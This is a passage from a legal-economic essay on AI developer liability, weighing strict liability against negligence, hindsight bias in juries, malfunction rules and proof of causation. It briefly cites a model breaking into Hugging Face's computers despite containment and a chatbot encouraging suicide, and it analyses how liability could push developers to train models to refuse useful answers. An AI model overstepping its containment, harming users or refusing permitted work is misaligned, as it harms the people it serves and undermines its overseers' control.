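Advocates can avoid many of these examples by limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. The rule would then cover a model that could design new pathogens on its own, but not one that sends e-mails efficiently. Ramakrishnan replies that courts would have trouble drawing this line. Even if the ability to carry out a long cyberattack on a power grid is abnormally dangerous, a court must still classify the ability to find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and then in simple code. He thinks any sensible answer would depend on weighing the risks against the benefits, which courts already do in negligence cases.

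He is right that the line would be hard to draw in computer security. But a legislature could start with a short list of capabilities that have few legitimate users, such as making a pathogen more contagious, and leave the rest to negligence law. A developer that blocked those capabilities would give up few benefits.

Existing doctrine creates another difficulty, because under the latest *Restatement* an activity in common use can't be abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source models from China would match the hacking ability of the company's newest model within a year and a half. If such capabilities do spread, a court might refuse to apply strict liability because everybody was taking the same risk, even though the risk would be no smaller. A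 legislature could drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon.

Some people who share Weil's fear of catastrophe oppose strict liability. They point out that it usually applies to people who impose risks mainly for their own benefit, such as those who blast with dynamite, whereas advanced AI could benefit society far more than it profits its developers. They consider it unfair to make a careful developer pay damages, and they doubt that governments competing for leadership in AI would adopt strict liability. They would rather set demanding duties of care and require developers to prove that they met them.

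This would help victims who can't see what happened inside the company, and it would still let the court weigh a model's benefits. But somebody would have to define the duties, and Weil thinks nobody yet knows enough to do that. The argument from fairness is also weak, because if the careful developer doesn't pay for the loss, the victim does, and she may have been just as careful.

### Capabilities that also protect people

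The most difficult cases involve models that help both attackers and defenders. A model that can find a weakness in a program can help a criminal exploit it or help the program's owner repair it. Anthropic says one of its models found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the attacks its model made possible and receive nothing for those it prevented. If a model prevented ten attacks and enabled two, all equally harmful, its developer would owe damages for the two even though the model had reduced the total harm.

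Ramakrishnan expects that as such models become common, publishing the weights of another one may often help defenders more than attackers. Attackers will have similar tools anyway, and outside researchers could use the weights to study the model's safety. He quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which reported in 2024 that security experts generally consider publishing security tools beneficial. That opinion comes from experience with older tools, which needed a skilled operator. Ramakrishnan says AI's effect on the balance between attack and defence is still an open question.

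Besides publishing the weights or withholding the model, the developer can release it first to the companies that run important software, so that they have time to repair that software. Ramakrishnan says Anthropic and OpenAI have used versions of this approach.

Suppose that in the first example, limiting the model to approved defenders would reduce the developer's profit from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, the outside benefits from $5 billion to $4 billion, and the expected harm from $2 billion to $0.2 billion. The limited release would be worth $4.3 billion to society, compared with $4 billion for a full release. A strictly liable developer would choose the limited release because it would gain $0.3 billion from it. Under negligence, a developer would make more money from the full release, unless it expected a court to consider the full release careless.

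So strict liability can lead to a better result than negligence even when the outside benefits are large. But if the limited release still did $0.8 billion of expected harm, the strictly liable developer would lose $0.3 billion by going ahead. It would withhold the model from everyone, and society would lose $3.7 billion.

### Weil's replies

Weil similarly argues that if developers can greatly reduce the risk without losing much of the benefit, the threat of liability mainly pushes them to do so. Sometimes this means moving more slowly. In the AXRP interview, he gave the example of a developer waiting six months for better tools to examine its model. He also suggested thinking of liability as a "misalignment tax" that would make releasing unsafe models more expensive than making them safe.

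Weil also writes that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. This is true only if the developer receives the benefits. Weil recognizes that many of them may go to other people, and he would have the government pay for those through grants, tax credits or prizes. He considers letting developers avoid paying for harm a poorly targeted subsidy, because the developers that create the most risk would gain the most from it.

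Weil's solution works in principle. If the government paid the developer the full value of the outside benefits, the developer in the first example would gain $4 billion ($1 billion + $5 billion − $2 billion) by releasing its model, so it would release it. The developer in the second would lose $0.5 billion by releasing its model, so it would withhold it. Both would make the right decision, and no court would have to judge whether they had been careful. Shavell has defended the same combination of strict liability and subsidies.

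Ramakrishnan doubts that officials could estimate the benefits of a technology with so many uses. He also argues that even a generous subsidy for developing or releasing a model wouldn't affect the developer's decisions about what to let the model do.

Suppose a model can write code that most people use to test their own computers but that a criminal could use to attack someone else's. Each answer earns the developer 10 cents and is worth $10 to other people. One answer in 100,000 leads to a crime that does $200,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $2 per answer. A strictly liable developer loses $1.90 on each answer, so it will train the model to refuse, even though society gains about $8 each time the model answers.

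A $5 billion grant for releasing the model wouldn't change this, because the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered that kind of question. The government would have to pay at least $1.90 per answer, and it would need similar payments for every other useful but risky thing the model could do. Ramakrishnan thinks legislatures are unlikely to create such a scheme and would need a lot of expertise to run it.

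The developer has some reason not to make its model too cautious, since customers may leave for a model that refuses less often. Customers' complaints will protect the kinds of answers many of them want, but will do less to protect answers that mainly benefit other people.

Weil's insurance requirement doesn't solve the problem either. He told AXRP that a developer should release a model only if its expected benefits to society exceed its costs, and that being able to afford insurance is a pretty good proxy for this. In the first example, full insurance would cost about $2 billion and the developer would earn only $1 billion, so it couldn't afford to release a model worth $4 billion to society. The insurer would base its price on the model's risk and would have no reason to consider the model's value to people who don't pay for it.

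Weil also argues that detailed regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability would for the same reduction in risk. This may be a good argument against regulation, but it doesn't help us choose between strict liability and negligence.

The objection still holds for benefits that the developer can't charge for and the government can't easily subsidise. It is strongest for published model weights, defensive security work and the many small decisions about what a model will answer. It is much weaker when a developer can earn enough from its customers to pay for the harm, or can make the model safer without making anyone much worse off.

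### What happened to research spending

All these examples depend on companies giving up useful products when their liability rises. The evidence from other industries is mixed, and some of it shows liability encouraging innovation.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) examined the liability costs and research spending of American manufacturers. At low and moderate levels of liability, companies with higher liability costs did more research. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research intensity (research spending relative to company size) by 15%. At very high levels, liability reduced it. Liability was more strongly linked to research on products than to research on manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that companies were trying to design safer products.

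The study compared large companies in the 1980s with one another, rather than following what happened when the law changed. A company that invents risky products may need both more research and more insurance, so some of the correlation may be unrelated to deterrence.

Changes in state law provide somewhat better evidence. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019) describes an earlier study by Galasso and Luo of states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Patenting of medical devices fell significantly in those states compared with others. Doctors who worry about lawsuits want devices that make injuries less likely, so reducing their liability seems to have reduced demand for them.

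### DuPont and the jaw implants

Galasso and Luo's 2019 paper is mainly about a case in which liability did discourage innovation. In the 1980s, a company called Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from the implants. It faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

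DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants of any kind. Other large suppliers did the same after a similar wave of lawsuits over breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo used a computer program to identify implant patents from their text, and compared their number with that of other medical device patents before and after 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants, since companies might have given up on those because the products had failed. The remaining implants and other devices had followed similar patenting trends before 1990, but afterward implant patenting fell by 36% compared with other devices.

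The drop was also larger for American companies than for foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. This makes patients' fear of implants a less likely explanation, because foreign companies would have lost those customers too. Galasso and Luo estimate that losing these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, though they don't subtract any gains from avoiding unsafe ones. DuPont's own patenting of plastics didn't fall, because the company earned almost all its money in other markets.

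In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting gradually began to recover four or five years later.

Galasso and Luo expect the same in other industries where a large company supplies a general-purpose input to many small innovators, and they name AI as a possible case. The supplier may abandon the riskiest uses if it can't predict the harm and the small companies are likely to go bankrupt, leaving it as the only defendant worth suing. An AI developer might refuse to let medical start-ups use its model, for example, while continuing to sell it to banks. According to Weil, Kevin Frazier worried that state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The implant study suggests that this could happen even if the small companies' own liability didn't change.

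The case supports Ramakrishnan's worry about suppliers but weakens his claim that judges can deal with it through negligence law. Existing doctrines protected suppliers of raw materials, and DuPont won at trial, but it still left the market because its defense cost thousands of times what it had earned. Suppliers got reliable protection only when Congress passed a statute.

### During the lawsuits

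Product makers may respond differently from their suppliers. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. When patients brought mass lawsuits over a type of device, the companies they sued became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. Other makers of such devices also cut back, but by less.

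The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered soon after they ended. Galasso and Luo found no decline in other types of device, even closely related ones, or in patenting. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. So companies seem to have delayed some new products but kept inventing, and to have put more effort into safety.

Companies might instead have cut back because the devices had serious problems, whether or not anybody sued. To check this, Galasso and Luo used two features of the regulatory system that affected the number of lawsuits. Regulators had kept reports of injuries from some devices out of the public database, which made lawsuits over those devices less likely. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that had passed the strictest federal review. Galasso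 and Luo found similar results when they considered only the differences in litigation that came from these two sources.

### From medical devices to AI catastrophes

No comparable study of AI developers seems to exist yet. The first lawsuits are still in the courts, so researchers would have few outcomes to measure. The medical studies are evidence that liability can change what companies invent, but several differences make them a poor guide to how AI developers would respond to the threat of liability for a catastrophe.

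A device company can stop introducing one type of implant and continue with the others, but an AI developer may use the same model for nearly all its products, so a lawsuit about one dangerous use could affect every customer. On the other hand, DuPont could leave the implant market at almost no cost, whereas a leading AI developer earns its money from its models and would be far more reluctant to stop selling them. It would probably drop unprofitable uses and restrict what its models can do long before it stopped developing new models.

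Medical companies learn about their liability from frequent injuries and claims. An AI developer might see no catastrophe for decades, so its response to liability would depend heavily on whether it believed warnings of one. A developer that dismissed the risk might ignore liability, while a more worried one might hold back useful models.

Patent counts also can't show whether society was better off. The 36% fall in implant patents probably deprived patients of many helpful devices. But if liability for catastrophes caused a similar fall in research on models that can design pathogens, many supporters of such liability would consider that a success.

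Finally, a catastrophe may be too large for liability to deter the developer much. Suppose the $2 billion of expected harm in the first example comes from a 0.02% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. A developer worth $1.4 trillion would expect to lose only $280 million. With $1 billion of profit to gain, it would release the model even under strict liability. Release would be the right decision if the outside benefits were $5 billion, but the wrong one if they were $0.5 billion. If the $2 billion came from many ordinary accidents instead, the developer could pay for all of them, so it would withhold the model in both cases.

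Ordinary strict liability is therefore more likely to discourage useful products because of harms a developer can afford to pay for than because of the catastrophes that worry Weil. His punitive damages are meant to make the developer take the whole $2 billion into account. If they did, the developer would also withhold the model worth $4 billion to society.

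## Hindsight bias and other errors of juries

A negligence standard can protect useful models only if juries can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Jurors are supposed to judge the developer by what it knew, or should have known, before the accident. But they know the accident happened, and this makes it seem more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, and critics of liability expect it to make juries find reasonable decisions negligent.

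### How hindsight changes a verdict

Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and a $10 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected loss is $5 million, so the precaution isn't worth taking and a developer that omits it isn't negligent. If the harm then occurs and jurors put the earlier chance at 0.1%, the expected loss becomes $50 million, and the developer looks negligent for not spending $10 million. A much smaller error would have the same effect, because the precaution would be worth taking at any chance above 0.02%.

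Part of the jurors' higher estimate may be sound reasoning. Suppose that before the release, well-informed people saw a 90% chance that the model couldn't cause this harm and a 10% chance that it posed a 0.1% risk of causing it, so the average risk was 0.01%. Once the harm happens, everyone knows that the model could cause it, and 0.1% becomes the correct figure. The developer still wasn't negligent, because it had no way of knowing this before the release. To judge the developer by what it could have known, jurors would have to ignore a true fact about the model that they learned from the accident.

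*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias from *outcome bias*, the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents were careless. Jurors with outcome bias might find the developer negligent even if they accepted the 0.01% figure.

### The flood and the railway

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias on 76 Stanford students, who listened to a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could hire an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to cause a flood. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. The recording told the students to apply this test.

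One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided, and only 24% wanted to hire an operator. Another group heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. In that group, 57.7% held the city liable. Most of the second group therefore found the city negligent for a choice that about three-quarters of the first group had also made.

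Each group had only about 25 students, and each student decided alone. The recording also left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff has to prove her case. Including it might have led fewer students to hold the city liable. The students who knew about the flood gave higher estimates of its probability, which is consistent with hindsight bias. But some may have decided who should win and then picked a probability above or below 10% to match, which would be closer to outcome bias.

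The experiment doesn't show which group estimated the risk better. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may underestimate the risk of harms that haven't happened yet. If so, the planning group was too relaxed, and a regulator might make the same mistake about an AI catastrophe. That wouldn't excuse the trial group, though, because jurors in a negligence case must judge the defendant by what seemed reasonable beforehand.

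Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed adults eligible for jury service a video about a railway company that safety officials had ordered to stop using a dangerous stretch of track. Some participants decided whether the company should obey the order. The others learned that the company had legally kept running trains until an accident polluted a river, and decided whether it should pay punitive damages.

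Hastie and Viscusi's *What Juries Can't Do Well* reports that, among 277 of these mock jurors, 33% decided against the company before the accident and 67% did afterwards. The increase is striking because punitive damages required the jurors to find recklessness, which is much worse than a poor decision about track repairs.

Mock jurors decided against the company almost as often when the accident did $240,000 of damage (66%) as when it did $24 million (68%). Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million, nearly ten times the smaller loss. The jurors may have thought the accident could easily have been worse, but they don't seem to have compared costs with expected harm in the way the economic model of negligence assumes.

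In other experiments, the severity of the harm did affect jurors' decisions. Greene (2021), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, describes mock jurors who considered the severity of an injury when deciding whether the defendant was liable, although it should have affected only the damages. Woody (1999) found that jurors couldn't ignore the plaintiff's injury when deciding on punitive damages.

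In the main published attack on the railway research, *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, the law professor Richard Lempert objected that the mock jurors never discussed the case with one another, as real jurors do. Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, replied that discussion is unlikely to correct a strong bias that individuals share. Exxon, which has an obvious interest in smaller punitive awards, helped pay for the research. But Lempert himself thought that jurors probably do have hindsight bias, and the flood experiment supports that view. Such experiments can't show how often the bias changes a real verdict.

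### Whether judges do better

Hastie and Viscusi also gave the railway case to 95 state judges. When the accident had not yet happened, 15% decided against the company, and when it had, 25% did. With so few judges, that difference could be due to chance. Both judges and jurors thought the accident almost twice as likely when they knew it had happened. The judges' main advantage was that they applied a stricter legal test. None of them awarded punitive damages unless they estimated that the benefits of the repair were at least 3.6 times its cost. But these judges were about to attend a course in law and economics, so they may have been more comfortable than other judges with comparing costs and benefits.

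In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including hindsight bias, and found all five. The judges seemed less prone than laypeople to two of the errors, but not to hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a later experiment in which 84 German judges considered a negligence case, some without knowing the outcome, and also showed the bias. Letting judges decide instead of juries would probably prevent some errors, especially about punitive damages, but many would remain.

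### How a developer would respond

Kamin and Rachlinski expect companies that fear hindsight bias to spend more on safety than the risk justifies. This doesn't happen in the AI example. If the jury is certain to find the developer negligent after the accident, the developer in effect faces strict liability. It then expects to pay 0.01% of $50 billion, or $5 million, and would still rather face that than spend $10 million on the precaution.

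Developers overspend when a precaution would persuade the jury to excuse them. Suppose a $10 million precaution would reduce the expected harm from $25 million to $20 million, a benefit to society of only $5 million. If a jury would blame the developer for omitting the precaution and excuse the developer for taking it, the precaution would save the developer $25 million in expected damages, so the developer would take it.

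Hindsight bias also weakens Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence, which is that a court can excuse a careful developer whose model benefits many other people. A developer that expects to lose in court after any serious accident will withhold the same useful models that it would withhold under strict liability.

### Warnings and split trials

Kamin and Rachlinski tried to correct the bias in a third group of students. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of other ways events could have turned out. The city's lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had happened and an operator had sat in a booth all winter for nothing. Even so, 56% held the city liable, almost the same share as without the warnings.

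Other researchers had already tried warning people about hindsight bias, urging them to try harder and rewarding them for unbiased answers, but none of these worked. Making people give reasons why events might have gone differently worked better. Kamin and Rachlinski therefore suggest a verdict form on which jurors must write down other possible outcomes. Conklin's *Mitigating Hindsight Bias* (2022) quotes an earlier judgment that attempts to correct the bias had been "largely unsuccessful", but he considers his own courtroom remedy highly promising. Hastie and Viscusi doubt that warnings from a judge or defence lawyer would help much in punitive damages cases.

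A court can also split the trial, so that the jury decides whether the defendant was negligent before it hears how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Kamin and Rachlinski cite evidence that this may lead juries to find fewer defendants liable. To remove hindsight bias completely, the court would have to hide the accident itself from the jury, a step Kamin and Rachlinski call unprecedented. Hiding a $50 billion AI catastrophe would be impossible, because every potential juror would have heard about it.

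### Whether strict liability avoids the problem

Strict liability is a simpler solution, because the jury no longer has to decide whether the developer was careful. In the example, a strictly liable developer rightly declines the $10 million precaution, and its liability doesn't change if jurors later believe the risk was 0.1%.

This is a good answer for compensatory damages if the law already treats the activity as abnormally dangerous. If a judge decides that after a catastrophe, hindsight may affect the decision, which depends partly on how large the risk was. A legislature could avoid this by deciding in advance. Products liability is a less reliable solution. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that since 1998, the *Restatement*'s test for a product's design has weighed its risks against its usefulness, much as in negligence. A jury applying this test after an accident is open to the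 same bias.

Weil's punitive damages reintroduce the problem, because the jury must estimate how likely a catastrophe was. Hindsight could make the award too low as well as too high. The $10 billion award in the earlier example was the expected uninsurable loss of $100 million divided by the smaller accident's 1% chance. If jurors who know the accident happened put its chance at 2%, the award falls to $5 billion. If they also double their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, the award returns to $10 billion. If they double only that estimate, the award rises to $20 billion.

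It isn't clear which error would be most common. The flood and railway experiments measured how people judge an accident that has happened, but this jury would also be judging a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Some jurors might treat the accident as a narrow escape, and others might conclude that the danger was never serious because no catastrophe followed.

Juries are also inconsistent when they set punitive damages. *Punitive Damages*, a book by Hastie, Viscusi and three other researchers, reports experiments with more than 600 mock juries. The juries largely agreed about how bad the defendant's conduct was, but their awards varied erratically, and discussion made the awards more severe. The publisher's description also mentions two identical real cases before the same judge, in which one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

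An advocate can therefore answer most of the hindsight objection by asking only for strict liability with compensatory damages. But that would leave the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

### Technical questions and missing beneficiaries

In a discussion below his first liability essay, Ball also asked how well suited judges and juries are to increasingly technical decisions, and wrote that the "empirical answer is not very". He cited no studies in that exchange. The experiments support his doubts about how well jurors estimate risk, but they didn't test whether jurors can understand how an AI system works.

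A reader of the essay argued that the same weakness would instead help AI companies, which will always be able to claim that they took reasonable care because courts can't tell whether their safety measures are meaningful. The courts' ignorance could help either side in a particular case, but the developer will usually have more experts. So it could offset some of the hindsight bias against developers, though there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out in each case.

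Juries may also overlook the people a product has helped. Solomon's *The Political Puzzle of the Civil Jury* quotes Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Wyeth v. Levine*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a drug's warning label. Alito thought juries were poorly equipped to weigh risks and benefits the way the federal drug regulator does, because they focus on the design or warning that may have hurt one plaintiff. The majority let the verdict against the drug company stand.

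Hastie and Viscusi quote a similar complaint from the federal judge Frank Easterbrook about a shop worker who was injured when somebody, probably a child, pressed an escalator's bright red emergency stop button. Easterbrook pointed out that jurors see the person hurt by a sudden stop, but not the people who would be hurt if the button were harder to find. He also thought the system resolves most product cases sensibly. In a trial over an AI model that finds weaknesses in software, the victim of one attack would be in court, but few of the people the model had protected would know that it had protected them.

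The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* adds that courts find it harder to judge new products than familiar ones. A new product can be safer overall and still create an unfamiliar kind of risk. If courts are biased against such risks, companies have less reason to develop the product.

### Deciding more before the accident

Ball suggests one compromise, which is to protect companies from liability if they follow best practices written by the industry or a standards body. A jury would then decide whether the company followed the practices instead of estimating the risk, which leaves much less room for hindsight bias. But Ball says nobody has good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk, so the practices might omit the precaution that would have mattered most.

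An expert panel would understand the technical evidence better than a jury. It might also be less biased, since Hastie and Viscusi cite medical research in which experts showed less hindsight bias. But Kamin and Rachlinski list studies in which surgeons and other doctors showed it too, and a panel that meets after a catastrophe knows what happened. It would be better if independent testers recorded their estimate of the risk before the model's release, and the court used that estimate unless the developer had misled the testers. Developers might resist this if they thought jurors would hold a written risk estimate against them.

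A statutory formula could also take decisions away from juries. Logue suggests a federal scheme for some AI injuries, modelled on workers' compensation, in which officials would pay victims according to a fixed schedule. That would make compensation more predictable, but it wouldn't provide a probability for a catastrophe. A legislature that wanted developers to pay for that risk could set the probability itself for each class of model. Hindsight wouldn't affect the figure, but any error in it would apply to every developer in the class.

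### When the malfunction speaks for itself

Ramakrishnan wants to make it easier for plaintiffs to reach a jury. An injured person normally needs evidence that the developer was careless, and often an expert to explain it. Ramakrishnan points out that most of the relevant experts work for the developers. Former employees of the developers founded many of the independent testing organisations, and he thinks many of these founders probably still own shares in the companies. The testers also depend on the developers for access to models, so they have reason not to testify against the developers.

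He therefore proposes a *malfunction rule*. A plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a plainly flawed way could take her case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness, and the jury would be allowed, but not required, to find for her. Many states already have such a rule for defective products. Negligence law has an older version, *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that usually results from it.

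Ramakrishnan suggests that a model might count as malfunctioning if it did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort for a human, or if it violated a clear safety expectation of its users or other people. Either definition would cover a chatbot that encouraged a user to kill himself. The first would probably also cover the break-in at Hugging Face, since it is a crime for a person to break into a company's computers. Hugging Face could then get its case to a jury without finding an expert to criticise OpenAI's containment.

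The rule invites hindsight error, because it lets jurors infer carelessness from the bad outcome. That inference is weaker the more often the same thing happens to careful developers. If 900 of 1,000 developers are careful and have a 1% chance of a certain malfunction, and the other 100 are careless and have a 5% chance, then on average nine careful developers and five careless ones will have the malfunction. Only 36% of the malfunctions come from careless developers, so a malfunction alone doesn't make carelessness more likely than not. If careful developers had a 0.1% chance instead, the share would be 85%, and the inference would be sound.

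The rule would therefore work well for failures that developers know how to prevent, but badly for those nobody yet understands. Weil thinks many of the most dangerous failures are of the second kind. The developer could still show the jury its tests and safeguards, but the experiments suggest that jurors who know about the accident would give this evidence too little weight.

Ramakrishnan might accept some of these errors. He finds it plausible that victims of the most egregious behaviour should recover damages even if the developer wasn't at fault, and he offers the malfunction rule as a cautious way to get much of that result. The harm to useful products should be small, since nobody benefits when a chatbot encourages suicide. But the more freely juries infer carelessness, the closer the rule comes to the strict liability he opposes. Courts could limit the rule to malfunctions that careful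 developers can usually prevent, but a plaintiff might then need an expert to show that the malfunction in her case was one of them.

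## Proving that an AI system caused the harm

A malfunction rule would help a plaintiff show that the developer was careless, but she would still have to prove that the model caused her injury. The same is true under strict liability, which removes the need to prove fault but still makes the developer pay only for harm it caused. This objection therefore applies to every liability rule. If victims can't prove causation, developers won't expect to pay.

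### One attack, four questions

Suppose a criminal breaks into a power company's computers and burns out its transformers, doing $1 billion of damage. A model helped him find the weakness and write the code. He also used free hacking tools and guides from the internet. The power company sues the model's developer.

The company first has to find out that the attacker used AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. A billion-dollar attack would get a far more thorough investigation, and the police might seize the attacker's computer. But if he works abroad for a hostile government, they may never identify him.

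The company must then show which model he used. The developer may have logs of his requests if he used the developer's own service, but not if he downloaded published weights and ran the model on his own computer. Ramakrishnan points out that the lack of logs makes causation harder to prove against a developer that publishes weights, which is the riskier kind of release.

Next, the company has to show that the model was a *but-for cause* of the attack, meaning that the attack wouldn't have happened without it. An event can have many but-for causes, so the model can be one even if the attacker is also guilty. If the free tools and guides would have been enough, the model wasn't a but-for cause, even though he used it. If he would have managed a smaller attack without the model, it caused only the additional damage.

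Experiments could help a court estimate this. Suppose testers gave a similar task to people with the attacker's skills, and 20% succeeded with public sources alone and 50% succeeded when they also had the model. If the model never hinders anyone, 30 of every 50 successes depended on it, so an attacker who succeeded with the model had a 60% chance of being someone who would have failed without it. If 35% could succeed with public sources alone, the chance would be only 30%. Courts sometimes reason this way about drugs and chemicals, and some want evidence that the exposure more than doubled the risk. The answer depends heavily on who the attacker was. An expert who would succeed 90% of the time without the model and 95% with it probably didn't need it.

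The developer could also argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model. Suppose two developers can each add a safeguard for $50 million, and the attacker will use whichever model lacks one, so the attack is prevented only if both add one. If each developer can escape liability by pointing to the other's model, neither has a reason to add a safeguard, although spending $100 million would prevent $1 billion of damage. If the developer whose model was used has to pay for the damage, both have a reason to add one. Courts make an exception to the but-for test when two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, reach it together. It is unclear whether they would also make an exception when the attacker could have used a rival's model but never did.

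The last question is whether the attacker's crime relieves the AI company of responsibility. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that under the modern approach it does if the company couldn't have foreseen the crime. AI companies openly warn that criminals may misuse their models, so they would have trouble calling a cyberattack unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's supreme court held that an organisation that keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against somebody stealing it and killing people with it. The comparison fits stolen model weights better than an ordinary customer's crime. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad policy.

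Criminal use may be an even greater obstacle to strict liability. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's supreme court emphasised that the danger must be inherent in the activity itself, not come from improper use of a product.

Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the event. A developer could easily foresee that somebody would use its model for a cyberattack, but not that this man would burn out these transformers. Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* for a broad description, because otherwise companies could use the unpredictability of AI to avoid liability altogether. Abungu (2026) reports in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that Weil and the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch take a similar view.

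Abungu adds that developers are partly responsible for this unpredictability, because they choose designs that perform well instead of ones people can understand. Abungu proposes that judges deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care should treat physical injury from an autonomous agent's misalignment, malfunction or misuse as foreseeable. Juries would still examine the details of each case. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it wouldn't help the power company. A broad view of foreseeability also doesn't help anyone prove that an attacker needed the model.

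### What the usual standard of proof does to deterrence

In a civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show that her claim is more than 50% likely to be true (Lawfare).

Suppose ten attacks like the one on the power company cost $1 billion each, and the evidence is equally good in all of them. If there is a 30% chance in each case that the model caused the attack, it caused about three of them, or $3 billion of expected harm. Every plaintiff loses, and the developer pays nothing. If the chance is 60%, the model caused about six of the attacks, but every plaintiff wins, so the developer pays $10 billion for $6 billion of expected harm.

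Both results distort the developer's decisions about safety. At 30%, a safeguard that prevented the three attacks would save society $3 billion and the developer nothing. At 60%, a safeguard that prevented three of the six attacks in which the model made the difference would leave seven attacks, and the model would have made the difference in only three of them (43%). The developer would then owe nothing, so the safeguard would save society $3 billion and the developer $10 billion. Preventing the other three attacks would save the developer nothing more.

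The standard has a good justification when a court must award either full damages or none. If the probability of causation is 30%, rejecting all ten claims produces three wrong verdicts, while accepting them would produce seven. But the three wrong verdicts all favour the developer, so a developer whose model often gave criminals a modest amount of help could contribute to a great deal of harm and never pay damages.

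Better evidence would reduce the problem even if the standard stayed the same. If logs showed that three of the ten attackers were beginners who had learned everything from the model, the victims of those three would win and the other seven victims would lose, which is the right result.

### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence claim also requires proof that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, not just that its model did. If the developer skipped a safety test, the power company has to show that the test would have led to a change that prevented the attack. Ramakrishnan reports that Weil considers this requirement a reason to prefer strict liability, because the opacity of AI models makes it hard to meet.

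Suppose there is a 60% chance that the attack would have failed without the model's help. If so, there is a 70% chance that proper testing would have prevented that help. Under strict liability, the company suing can prove its case because 60% is above the 50% threshold. Under negligence, it loses because the chance that the missing test caused the harm is only 42% (60% × 70%).

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless. If a manufacturer leaves out a warning, some courts presume that the customer would have obeyed it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain didn't try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court ordered the defendant to pay full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United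 States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned more generally that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability could make causation harder to prove. Juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness helps a plaintiff whose evidence of causation is weak. If the plaintiff didn't have to show carelessness, judges might examine causation more strictly and dismiss more cases. He admits this is speculative. A plaintiff could reduce the problem by presenting evidence of carelessness anyway, perhaps to support a claim for punitive damages.

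Ramakrishnan is right that courts can be flexible, but their flexibility does more to compensate victims than to correct developers' incentives. If juries found for all ten plaintiffs in the 30% example, the developer would go from paying nothing to paying $10 billion for $3 billion of expected harm.

In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue that courts can often decide AI cases without knowing how a model reached its decision, by asking whether the developer acted reasonably or whether the model's design was defective. Abraham seems to have become more optimistic. Ramakrishnan quotes an earlier article in which Abraham and Robert Rabin warned that disputes over the engineering of automated vehicles would put "overwhelming stress" on traditional tort law. Ramakrishnan thinks such fears are probably overblown, since courts handle cases about human error without understanding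 the brain.

This answers much of the worry about opacity when the question is whether the developer was at fault. But the power company's main difficulty is showing what the attacker could have done with free tools and guides, and a court wouldn't know that even if it fully understood the model. A plaintiff would have to prove causation under any of the rules Abraham and Sharkey would apply.

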